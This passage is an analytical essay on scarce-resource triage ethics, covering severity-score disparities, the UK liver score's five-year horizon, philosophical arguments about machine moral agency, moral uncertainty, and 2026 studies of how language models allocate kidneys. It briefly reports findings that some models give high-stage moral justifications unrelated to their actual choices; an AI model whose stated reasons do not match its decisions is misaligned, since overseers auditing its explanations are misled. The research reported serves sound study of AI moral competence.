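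A severity score can also put Black patients at a disadvantage when its predictions are right. *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) modelled a shortage with enough ventilators for only half the patients. Black patients had higher SOFA scores and more chronic illness, which gave them lower priority and lower survival. But in the 2023 New York simulation, the state's guideline did not worsen existing disparities, so the effect seems to depend on the rule and the population. Where the higher scores reflect a real difference in risk, for example because poverty has left more people with kidney disease, recalibrating the score won't remove the disparity. The hospital then has to decide whether to accept fewer survivors for the sake of equity, a question Holzer and colleagues tried to answer with thresholds.

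The Pittsburgh framework gives both problems as reasons for its neighbourhood deduction. The deduction is a reasonable way to compensate people whose living conditions have made them sicker, but the antibody lottery's records indicate that it is a poor way to correct a predictor that overestimates Black patients' risk. Only 44.6% of the Black patients eligible for the lottery lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and 1,421 of the 1,800 eligible people in those neighbourhoods were White. Those figures describe people with weak immune systems in one health system, not patients in intensive care. If the pattern were similar in intensive care, the deduction would miss more than half of the Black patients whose risk the score had overestimated, and most of the people who benefited from it would be White.

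### The horizon of the UK liver score

The British liver scheme ranks patients by the survival they would gain from a transplant, but its models look only five years ahead. This limit barely affects patients who would live a short time either way, though it can reverse the order of others, as in the example of the three invented patients in the first section.

| Patient | Years without and with transplant | Full gain | Gain within five years |
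|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 and 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Q | 1 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 3 and 10 | 7 | 2 |

R would gain the most from a transplant, but Q comes first when the score counts only the first five years. P's score falls to zero because he would survive all five years without a new liver. The rule is supposed to rank patients by benefit, but in this example it picks the same person as a rule based on urgency.

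Narayanan and colleagues argue that the five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Nobody can score more than five years minus the time they would survive without a transplant. A 30-year-old who would live three years without a transplant can therefore score no more than 2, even if a new liver would give her another forty years. A 65-year-old who would live one year without a transplant and six with one scores 4. If younger people tend to survive longer with the same degree of liver disease, they will tend to score lower, and most of their potential gain comes after the five years included in the score.

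The scheme's defenders can point to Allen and colleagues' report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the two years after it began. That is good evidence that the scheme improved on the old system of geographic zones, but total deaths could fall even if younger patients were doing worse than they would under a longer horizon. Five years also has a practical advantage, because statisticians can check five-year predictions against fairly recent transplants, whereas thirty-year predictions would rest on operations from the 1990s, when surgery and drugs were different.

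Pittsburgh's framework also ignores expected survival beyond one year, to protect disabled and poor patients. Critics of the liver score object to a similar limit because it takes priority away from the young. Both can be right about the effects, because a short horizon favours people with few years ahead of them. Its fairness depends on whether a decision-maker is more worried about disabled patients losing out to healthy ones or about 30-year-olds losing out to 65-year-olds.

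### What better data would change

Better data could correct a miscalibrated severity score, fill in missing blood tests and extend the period the liver score covers, but the data are difficult to collect once a rule is in force. A hospital that follows a score strictly never learns how the patients it turned away would have fared on a ventilator, so if the score overestimates one group's risk, the hospital may never find the mistake in its own records. Walsh and colleagues could study the question only because New York's hospitals had found a ventilator for every patient in their sample. A lottery makes such data easier to collect because, as White points out, it creates a natural experiment by leaving similar people with and without the drug.

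More accurate predictions would also reduce the number of lives lost by promoting equity. The bus driver's deductions cut the chance of saving a life from 80% to 40% because nobody knew whether he or the teacher would survive. If doctors could tell for certain, then, leaving aside patients with end-stage conditions, everyone who would survive on a ventilator would get 1 point for risk and everyone who would die anyway would get 4. Even with both deductions, a patient who was going to die would score 2 and rank behind every survivor. The deductions would affect only the order of people whom a ventilator would save, so no additional lives would be lost.

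If predictions were perfect but there were still fewer ventilators than people who could be saved, all of those people would have the same risk score. Their jobs, addresses and ages would decide which of them lived, and a lottery would break any remaining ties. Today a triage team can often say that the patient it chose had a better chance of survival. With perfect predictions, it could not say that when choosing between two people whom the ventilator would save, so it would have to defend the deductions, the age rule and the lottery entirely on moral grounds.

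## Whether a machine can evaluate the ethics of its own decisions

To defend its rule on moral grounds, a triage team must know what the rule is for and be able to answer objections to it. Whether software could do the same depends on what "evaluating a decision" means. The possible meanings are easiest to tell apart in a case the rule's designers did not foresee.

Suppose a hospital wrote its triage rule for a respiratory pandemic, in which nearly every patient needs a ventilator for about ten days. The rule uses the Pittsburgh risk bands and gives priority to the patient with the lower score. One ventilator is free. A woman with pneumonia has a 20% risk of dying even with the ventilator and scores 1. A man with heart disease has a 30% risk and scores 2. He cannot breathe because a nurse mistakenly gave him a drug that paralysed his muscles, and he will need the ventilator for only a day.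 Tomorrow another pneumonia patient, with the same risk as the woman, will need a ventilator. Any patient who doesn't get one will die.

The rule gives the ventilator to the woman, which saves an average of 0.8 of the three people. Treating the man today and the new patient tomorrow would save an average of 1.5 (0.7 + 0.8).

### Four things that evaluating can mean

Checking means comparing a decision with a given rule. A program can confirm that the woman scores 1 and the man 2, and report that choosing her complies with the rule. This would catch a nurse's mistake in adding up the points, but here the decision passes the check even though it leads to more deaths.

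Forecasting means predicting who will be affected and how. A program could produce the figures of 0.8 and 1.5 by predicting each patient's time on the ventilator and the next day's arrivals. Its designers would have to ask for those predictions in advance, and the figures count against the rule only if saving more people matters.

Noticing a misfit means seeing that the rule suits this case badly. If ordinary software stores "save as many lives as possible" as the rule's aim, it can detect that 1.5 is more than 0.8 and alert the triage officer. The problem raised by the nurse's mistake is harder to detect. The hospital caused the man's condition, so it may owe him something it does not owe the other two. Comparing the rule with its stated aims of saving lives and equitable access would not reveal such a debt, so the program would have to recognise a moral consideration that nobody had listed.

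Someone who answers for a rule holds it for reasons, can give those reasons to the woman's family if the man gets the ventilator, and will change the rule if the family shows that the reasons are bad. Printing an explanation is not enough, because a program could print one that had nothing to do with how it chose.

In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four classes that partly match these abilities. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, such as a ventilator. An implicit ethical agent represents no moral ideas but behaves acceptably because its designers built it that way. For example, a program with no data on income cannot favour the rich. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons from them to a decision. A full ethical agent,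 such as an ordinary adult, also makes moral judgements and can justify them, and people usually credit it with consciousness, intentions and free will.

An implicit agent can check and forecast. Recognising the debt to the man would take an explicit agent, and being accountable for the rule seems to take a full one. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their code restricts them. Much of the disagreement about moral machines arises because one side claims that explicit agents are possible, while the other denies that full agents are.

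### Can people reduce moral judgement to rules?

Some of the best-known sceptical arguments come from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) looked for objections that would hold however good the technology became.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, which means reducing it to a list of rules.
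2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise they draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that any moral code, however detailed, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. The case of the paralysed man is an example. The hospital could amend its rule to count survivors per day of ventilator use, but that would be a mistake on a day when nobody else was waiting. It could add an exception for quiet days and another for patients whom the hospital itself has harmed, but on McDowell's view the list of exceptions would never end.

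The argument's conclusion does not follow, because its two premises use "rules" in different senses. The first premise, that a machine has to run on rules, is true only if rules are whatever instructions a computer carries out, including the billions of numbers inside a trained model. The second is about general principles that a person could write down and follow, such as "prefer the patient with the better chance", and McDowell may well be right that no list of these is complete. But a system that learns from thousands of cases does not need such a list, just as a person who speaks grammatically does not need a grammar book.

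Many human triage officers are not free to use uncodified judgement either. An officer who followed the Pittsburgh framework would also give the ventilator to the woman. If moral judgement cannot be codified, that is a reason to let officers depart from written rules, whether or not a computer is involved.

Purves and colleagues accept that a machine could still make fewer mistakes overall. They distinguish factual mistakes, mistakes in carrying out a decision and genuinely moral mistakes. Suppose a tired officer misreads the medical facts in 15 cases out of 100. A program misreads them in 5 and also mishandles 2 cases that its rule does not fit. The program makes 7 mistakes to the officer's 15, so a hospital that cared only about the number of mistakes would use the program.

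### Do machines act for moral reasons?

To resist that conclusion, Purves and colleagues argue that right decisions are not enough.

1. There is a moral objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to anything that cannot act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for a reason means treating some consideration as counting in favour of the action, which requires an attitude such as a belief or a desire.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
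4. So there is a moral objection to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

They support the first premise with examples of soldiers who obey the laws of war for bad reasons or for none. A racist might enjoy killing people of another race but shoot only at lawful targets. A sociopath might also shoot only at lawful targets, without seeing any moral significance in it. A government that deliberately recruited an army of sociopaths would trouble most people, even if its soldiers never broke a rule. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, connect unease about autonomous weapons with the claim that artificial agents cannot understand the value of a human life.

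Part of the worry about the racist soldier is that he might shoot the wrong people when nobody is watching. His motives are evidence of what he would do in other situations, and a thoroughly tested program may not raise the same doubt. But this does not fully answer the objection, because a committee that favoured a patient for donating to the hospital would wrong the other patients even if she was also the one who would benefit most.

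Lotteries are a better counterexample. UPMC used them to decide who received scarce COVID-19 drugs, and a random number generator has no reasons for its picks. Few people think this made the lotteries wrong, since staff had moral reasons for choosing a lottery and for setting its odds. A defender of the argument can answer that the people who set up a lottery have decided how it should treat every case, whereas a system that extends or overrides a rule may produce a decision that nobody had reasons for. If so, the argument is weak when software applies the Pittsburgh score as written, but much stronger if the software itself decides that the paralysed man should go first.

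The third premise depends on what counts as a belief. A program that stores the man's expected time on the ventilator and uses it to rank him has something that works like a belief, though it may have no conscious experience of holding it. Purves and colleagues think a stronger attitude is necessary. But they allow that other considerations can outweigh the objection, for example if machines made significantly fewer mistakes than people. They also accept that the objection applies to driverless cars. It would even apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, though not to an ordinary landmine, and most people would still prefer the one that spared civilians.

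### Remorse and moral authority

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults a phone app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam is being shallow, but nobody would say that of Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest, or of Charles, who lets a garage diagnose his car. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference, in roughly these steps.

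1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who cannot pass it to someone else and who may feel remorse about it.
2. A decision can belong to a machine in this way only if it makes sense to suppose that the machine might feel remorse.
3. That makes sense only if others could tell real remorse from a false show of it, which they do through a person's face, body and life among them.
4. Machines have no such faces, bodies or lives.
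5. So machines do not make moral decisions, and any moral decision involved in using them belongs to the people who design or use them.

Sparrow makes a similar point about advice. He argues that a person's experience of a terrible choice gives weight to what they say about it, so a sentence that would be banal on a tea towel can be profound when that person says it. He allows that a machine could help Adam as a book might, by explaining a theory or a way of framing the problem, but thinks it could not have moral authority because it has not lived a life that could give its words weight.

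The philosopher Carissa Véliz reaches a similar conclusion without relying on faces or life stories. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises her argument, a moral agent has to be autonomous and morally responsible, and because algorithms feel no pleasure or pain, they can be neither. Her argument would fail if a machine became sentient. Sparrow doubts that even sentience would be enough, since people could not be sure that a machine's output showed what was going on inside it.

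One reply is that Adam's fault was failing to think, and that he would be just as shallow if he obeyed a wise uncle without question. Consulting the app would look more like taking the decision seriously if it had pointed out that his father spent his career arguing for the greater good but often put his family first, and Adam had thought about that for a night. Sparrow could accept this, because Adam would then be making the decision himself.

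Unlike a son, a triage officer should have no personal tie to the patients, and any two officers should reach the same answer, so triage resembles Brian's calculation more than Adam's dilemma. Sparrow's argument applies better to the people who wrote the rule, and to the officer who learns about the nurse's mistake and has to decide whether to depart from the rule.

The third step is the most doubtful. People with severe facial paralysis can feel remorse, and people judge remorse partly by whether someone later apologises, makes amends and acts differently. Some of this behaviour could be useful in a machine whether or not the machine feels anything. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots working alongside soldiers would need to interpret and respond to human blame, since they will certainly make mistakes. Sparrow would say that a robot that corrected itself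 when blamed was still not sorry. That seems right, but a hospital may care more about whether the machine corrects itself than whether it is sorry.

### Whether anyone should build artificial moral agents

Even if explicit ethical agents are possible, there may be no good reason to build them. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued this in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), which uses "artificial moral agent" to mean a machine capable of moral reasoning. They examined researchers' usual reasons for building such machines, including preventing harm, earning public trust, preventing immoral use, reasoning better than humans and understanding human morality better. They found none convincing and want commercial development of these machines to stop until someone offers better reasons.

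A machine can prevent harm without moral reasoning. A lawnmower that stops when it touches a foot does this, and engineers would call the mechanism a safety feature. A hospital could treat its triage software the same way. It could program an alert for any patient whose expected time on a ventilator is far from ten days, and leave the moral question to the triage officer.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in *Making Moral Machines* (2020) that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They would replace the general question with narrower ones about which kind of agent suits which purpose and setting. The triage alert partly supports their view. However, it works only because somebody anticipated unusual treatment times, and no such alert would detect the hospital's debt to the man. Software needs some ability to recognise moral problems if it is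 to flag unforeseen ones. Sparrow's doubts extend to this ability, since he thinks his argument also matters for machines meant to identify dilemmas and then call a person.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* makes the stronger claim that a machine able to help with a wide range of tasks cannot be good unless it makes its own moral judgements. This argument applies to a general-purpose language model that a doctor asks about a ventilator, but not to a ventilator program, which has only one task. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, note that neither van Wynsberghe and Robbins nor Formosa and Ryan explicitly start from a particular school of ethics, and assess the dispute from Aristotle's. The choice of school matters because a follower of Aristotle expects good judgement to come from character and experience, while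 a utilitarian may ask only whether the machine's decisions turn out well.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

A machine with explicit moral theories still has to act when it is unsure which of them is right. Philosophers including William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended treating this uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is a number for how strong the reasons for choosing it are according to a given theory. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by how probable they think that theory is, then adds up the results. They choose the option with the highest total.

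Suppose a program has a credence of 0.6 in a benefit theory and 0.4 in a priority theory, and has to choose between options X and Y.

| | Benefit theory (0.6) | Priority theory (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 6 + 0.8 = 6.8 |
| Y | 8 | 9 | 4.8 + 3.6 = 8.4 |

Y wins because X is only slightly better on the benefit theory, the more probable of the two, and much worse on the priority theory. The method is attractive because a careful person who thought the benefit theory a little more likely might also give up a small gain to avoid what could be a serious injustice.

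But the benefit theory's scale is arbitrary. If a programmer multiplies its numbers by ten, the theory still ranks X above Y, and the gap is still a fifth of X's score. The totals, however, become 60 + 0.8 = 60.8 for X and 48 + 3.6 = 51.6 for Y. The result switches from Y to X once the multiplier passes 7/3, or about 2.3. Neither theory fixes the multiplier, because the benefit theory covers only benefits and provides no way to compare them with units of the priority theory.

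This affects the fairness weights described earlier, because only the ratios between weights matter within a single theory, but their sizes matter too once a program mixes theories. For example, suppose patient A has had 30 healthy years and would gain 22.5 expected life-years, while patient C has had 15 and would gain 12. If the priority theory divides each gain by the square of the patient's healthy years so far, a year for C counts four times as much as a year for A. The designer has to give one of them a weight of 1 and could choose either.

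| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit theory | 22.5 | 12 |
| Priority theory if C's weight is 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 15.8 | 12 |
| Priority theory if A's weight is 1 | 22.5 | 48 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 22.5 | 26.4 |

A gets the ventilator in the first version and C gets it in the second. The two designers agree on every medical fact, both theories and both credences, and differ only on a convention that looks like a technical detail.

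A natural remedy is to give every theory the same range by scoring its best option 1 and its worst 0. With only two options, this removes any information about how much is at stake. X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4, so the program follows the more probable theory. Now suppose there is a third option, Z, which neither theory favours and which scores 0 on the benefit theory and 1 on the priority theory before rescaling. After rescaling, X has an expected score of 0.65 and Y has 0.88, so the program chooses Y instead. As with the vial that fell off the table in Beckstead and Ord's example, an option that nobody would choose changes who is treated. A designer could avoid this by fixing the range over all the cases the hospital might face, but would then have to decide which cases to include.

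The program could also always follow the theory with the highest credence. That makes the scales irrelevant, but the choice then depends on how the designer divides the theories. If the designer splits the benefit theory into one that counts lives and one that counts years, each with a credence of 0.3, the priority theory becomes the most probable at 0.4 and the choice changes from X to Y.

Under the original method, an improbable moral theory can determine the decision if it assigns extreme values. Suppose the program assigns a 1% probability to a theory on which taking a ventilator from a patient is as bad as 1,000 deaths. In expectation that counts as 10 deaths, so the program would not move a ventilator unless doing so saved about ten more lives. If the theory forbids the act absolutely, the program would not move the ventilator however many lives that would save.

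A cautious hospital could run the calculation with several scales and refer the case to an officer whenever the top-ranked option depends on the scale. The calculation would still cover only the theories somebody had entered, so it would leave out the hospital's debt to the paralysed man unless one of those theories included it.

### Acceptable answers and moral competence

Language models learn from text that includes most of what people have written about ethics, so nobody has to enter ethical theories by hand. They often give moral answers that people like. In the study *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated a language model's evaluations higher in quality than human ones, and the gap was larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention. The researchers suggest that the model's justifications may have been more impartial and nuanced.

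Haas and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that such results show moral performance and not moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), published by co-author Joshua May's university, a system performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and is competent if it produces them because of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues say that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale, and the UAB Reporter article gives organ allocation as a decision for which it would matter. A system that had learned to imitate published answers could pass a hospital's test of 500 familiar cases and still fail on the paralysed man's case.

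*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 evaluation papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that they focused mainly on whether models match human judgements. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) object that the usual test cases already highlight the morally relevant features. Their own tests also examine whether a model can pick out those features from irrelevant detail and recognise when it needs more information. They conclude that standard tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, since real triage notes do not mark which facts matter.

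Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested for moral competence without deciding which answers are right. They put nine models in charge of three simulated jobs, each ending in a choice with reasons on both sides. In one, a monitoring system has found a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review, and waiting may let the leak spread. The team wrote five versions of each story with the same morally relevant facts, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times. They also wrote versions in which everyone affected and everyone in authority wanted the same thing.

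The researchers then measured four properties. A model's choices should not change with the wording, and as the stakes rise, they should move in one direction or stay the same. The model should not choose at random, although always waiting for a human is acceptable. When everyone agrees on an option, it should take that option. No model met all four standards in all three jobs. Rewording the story changed how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points, and by more than 50 points in at least one case for eight of the nine models. Success in one job did not carry over to the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on a job answering a bank customer's questions about privacy.

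Three stories are a small sample, and newer versions have replaced several of these models. A more basic limitation is that a rigid rule would do very well. The Pittsburgh score gives the same answer whatever the wording, never reverses as risk rises and chooses at random only to break ties, yet it would still give the ventilator to the woman. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for their score could push models towards rigid rule-following. They describe the four properties as necessary for competence, but not sufficient.

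There is also evidence that models' stated reasons can fail to match their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric? (2026)* assessed 13 models on a scale of moral reasoning stages. All of them mostly produced reasoning from the two highest stages, far more than people do, and some gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. A hospital that used such a model's explanations to audit its decisions could be checking reasons that the decisions weren't based on.

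Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that pessimists about LLMs' moral reasoning have overstated their case. They returned to *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores a model's analysis of a dilemma against a list of considerations written by philosophers. Leading models' free-form answers covered about 70% of those lists. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked three leading models to write such a list, as the philosophers had, the models covered 84% to 89%. The philosophers also missed more than twice as many of the models' considerations as the models missed of the philosophers'.

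This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86% of the philosophers' lists, compared with 84% for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, though LLaMA's free-form answers covered only 54%. Either moral knowledge is very easy to acquire or a long list of considerations will match most of what a philosopher writes. Zhu and Lazar agree that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different abilities. In triage, organising them is the difficult part, since everybody knows that survival, age and need might matter.

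### A test that could separate them

According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on new cases that they cannot have seen in training, presenting each case in several wordings and formats, and varying both relevant and irrelevant details. The ventilator case can serve as an example if the tester leaves out the nurse's mistake, since people disagree about how much it should count. If the aim is to save the most lives, the man should get the ventilator, based on the figures given.

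| Change to the case | What a competent system would do |
|---|---|
| Different names, wording, order of patients or answer format | Still choose the man |
| The man needs ten days on the ventilator | Choose the woman |
| Nobody else will need the ventilator tomorrow | Choose the woman |
| The notes do not say how long the man needs | Ask |

A fixed score that always ranks the woman first would fail the original case, and a model that had memorised "choose the man" would fail the second and third changes. The tester can also check the system's explanations. If its explanation for choosing the man is that the ventilator would be free tomorrow, but it still chooses him when he needs the ventilator for ten days, that was not its reason. With enough unfamiliar cases, a system that only imitated good answers would be very unlikely to pass.

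A failure would need careful interpretation. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* notes that models can fail because of the prompt or the required format, and that researchers often give human participants instructions and practice but don't give them to models. Triage officers should therefore take the same test under the same conditions. Some of them might also overlook the length of treatment.

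The tester must also decide which details are relevant, and authorities disagree about that. Changing a patient's age from 40 to 60 should affect the decision under the Australian and New Zealand guidelines when clinical priority is similar, but it should have no effect under the Spanish ones. Haas and colleagues think testers may eventually need separate tests for different cultures.

No version of the test would show that a system can answer for its decisions in Sparrow's sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* observes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models lack it. May does not think they have the weaker kind of competence either, though he says future systems might.

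## How language models allocate when asked

Four studies from 2026 recorded how language models respond to medical dilemmas, including who should get a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices between two patients with people's choices in earlier surveys. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* also used pairs of patients, but one patient in each pair had damaged their own health. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cases about rare diseases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians on a wider range of clinical dilemmas.

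| Study | Cases | Models | Human comparison | Newest models include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | Pairs of kidney patients | 9 | Earlier surveys | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* | Pairs in which one patient harmed their own health | 12, in 19 configurations | Earlier survey | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 208 rare-disease dilemmas | 11 | None | GPT-5 |
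| Chandak and colleagues | 50 clinical dilemmas | 12 | 25 US physicians | GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |

A configuration is a model with its reasoning mode on or off. In reasoning mode, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. The first two studies cover only who gets a scarce treatment. The other two also cover different dilemmas, such as whether doctors should give a patient a risky experimental therapy that she wants.

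### Which facts about a patient decide

Dickerson and colleagues first gave the models 14 pairs of patients, described only by age, alcoholic drinks per day and number of dependants. Each model went through the set 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models nearly always chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less predictable about dependants. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models shared most people's preference for the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when age or drinking differed too. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependants.

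The next experiment tested how the models combine several facts about a patient. Patients were 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Every model agreed with the 289 human respondents about which two patients should rank highest and which two lowest, but not about the trade-offs in between. People usually put age ahead of drinking, though they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who rarely drank, even if that patient was older.

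A small difference in weights could produce this disagreement. The invented points below reproduce the DeepSeek models' choices in one column and people's usual choices in the other.

| | Like DeepSeek | Like people |
|---|---|---|
| Being 30 instead of 70 | 4 | 3 |
| Rarely drinking | 2 | 2 |
| No cancer | 1 | 2 |
| **Total for a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission** | 4 | 3 |
| **Total for a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks** | 3 | 4 |

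In the first column, age outweighs the other two facts combined, so the younger patient always gets priority. Dickerson and colleagues compare such behaviour to a strict ordering, in which one consideration always comes before the rest. But the experiment used only two ages, 30 and 70, so it cannot show whether the ordering is strict or the 40-year gap just carries a large weight. A model that always prefers a 30-year-old to a 70-year-old might still choose between patients aged 69 and 70 based on their drinking.

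The team also used pairs of patients, taken from an earlier study, that were designed to divide people. When one patient was better on every count, more than 90% of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and the models agreed with them. When the considerations conflicted, most models often sided with the minority. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. If one patient had committed more serious crimes, models often favoured the other, even when dependants or drinking habits pointed the other way.

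Some of these priorities depended on the chat history. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they answered all 28 questions in one chat, and age ahead of drinking when each question came in a new one. A doctor who used one chat for a whole shift could therefore get different priorities from a colleague who started a new chat for each patient. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the study, kept the same preferences on the 14 original pairs when the researchers removed its memory of earlier questions, changed their order or swapped the two patients' positions. Removing that memory changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in 36% of those pairs.

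### When models choose a lottery

Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it in most kinds of case, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but much less often than people did. The researchers also tried other options for not choosing a patient, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". These made some difference to a few models, but indecision stayed rare.

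*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* found almost the opposite. In its main kidney cases, Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, and Patient A had not. B had since stopped, and the doctor expected both patients to recover equally well and live equally long. Respondents could choose A, B or a random draw. People chose A 67.6% of the time, B 3.2% and the random draw about 29%. Reasoning models chose A only 9.4% of the time, and non-reasoning models 24.7%. Most model configurations chose the random draw in nearly every trial.

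If a hospital settled each case by asking one person from the survey, B would get the kidney about 18% of the time, from the 3.2% who chose B and half of the 29% who chose a random draw. If the hospital asked a reasoning model instead, B would get it at least 45% of the time, because more than 90% of answers would either name B or give B an even chance.

The researchers attribute the difference between the two studies to how the patients differed. In the first study, patients differed in age, dependants or health, which are common grounds for allocation, so the models had a reason to choose. In the second, patients differed only in past behaviour, the case stated that its medical effects were equal, and the models did not use that behaviour as a reason to choose. The preference for a random draw did not depend on the words "decide randomly". In a retest, five models chose the third option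 in 79% of trials when it was labelled "decide randomly", 74% when it was "flip a coin" and 78% when it was "leave it to chance". The share fell to 59% when the label was "decline to choose", which suggests that many of the answers were choices of an equal chance rather than refusals to answer.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Some pairs in the first study differed only in how much the patients drank, which is also a health-harming behaviour, and most models chose the lighter drinker almost every time. This is probably because the descriptions did not make the patients' prospects equal, so a model could treat heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good. On that reading, the models in both studies count drinking against a patient only when it predicts a worse result, not when it merely shows who is to blame.

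A further test in the second study, which adapted the cases to lung cancer and hip replacement, fits this reading. In the hip cases, smoking raised the risk of infection and poor healing after surgery but had not caused the disease. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a random draw in every kidney and lung trial that involved smoking, but gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85% of trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro shifted in the same direction, from 33% to 73%. But most models did not shift, and the average difference between diseases was not statistically significant. Only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies, so differences between older and newer models may also explain part of the contrast. A direct test would present the same two drinkers to the same models, with and without the sentence about equal prospects.

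### Blame without consequences

The models randomised even though they held B responsible for the behaviour. They rated B's responsibility at 4.43 on average on a five-point scale, almost the same as people's 4.42. But the models thought it more unfair to decide on the basis of that behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. On this point the models are closer to the American Medical Association's code than the public is.

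The models were also much more sensitive than people to whether B could have known the risk. Across all configurations, the share of answers favouring A fell from 24.2% when both patients had known the risk to 7.5% when neither had known or could easily have found out, while people's ratings of responsibility hardly changed. The models treated a patient who had received false advice much like one who had no information, and it made little difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI system.

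*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* suggests that reasoning strengthens the preference for a draw. The difference between 9.4% and 24.7% is weak evidence for this, because the two groups contain different models. Llama 4 Scout, which ran only without reasoning, chose A almost every time and never randomised. It alone accounts for about nine of the 24.7 points. In a fairer comparison, the seven models that ran in both modes randomised in 88.0% of trials with reasoning on and 81.5% with it off, and two of them produced most of that difference.

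The researchers also examined the written reasoning of five configurations. In 97% of the trials where a model rated B highly responsible but still chose a draw, the text acknowledged that responsibility but cited fairness as the reason to set it aside. This counts against the idea that the models failed to connect the two questions. But the researchers sorted the texts mainly by keywords, and models' stated reasons can differ from what produced their choices. The hip replacement cases are better evidence in one respect, because the researchers changed a fact and observed whether the choice changed too.

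The format also affected these answers. In the main experiment, models answered many scenarios in one conversation and chose a random draw 83% of the time. When each question was asked separately, the figure was 64%. Random allocation was still the most common answer, but some of the preference for it in the main experiment seems to come from models repeating their earlier answers.

### Who is named as the decision-maker

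Users also tell a model who has to decide, sometimes without intending that detail to matter. Zhao and colleagues reported that the stated decision-maker affected the choices far more than which model was answering. GPT-4.1 drafted their cases from databases of rare diseases, other AI agents criticised the drafts, and six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds reviewed those that passed. Each case set two principles against each other from among autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The models being tested saw only the story and had to answer "A" or "B".

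The models favoured justice most often, choosing the option that stood for it between 57% and 70% of the time when there was one. The largest share of these choices fell under equality, meaning equal distribution of resources, and fewer fell under need or correcting disadvantage. The equality category is broad. Its short definition concerns whether a therapy costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable if it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that refuses such a therapy counts as favouring equal distribution, though a health service that maximised QALYs might refuse it for a different reason. The result therefore does not show that the models would allocate ventilators by lottery.

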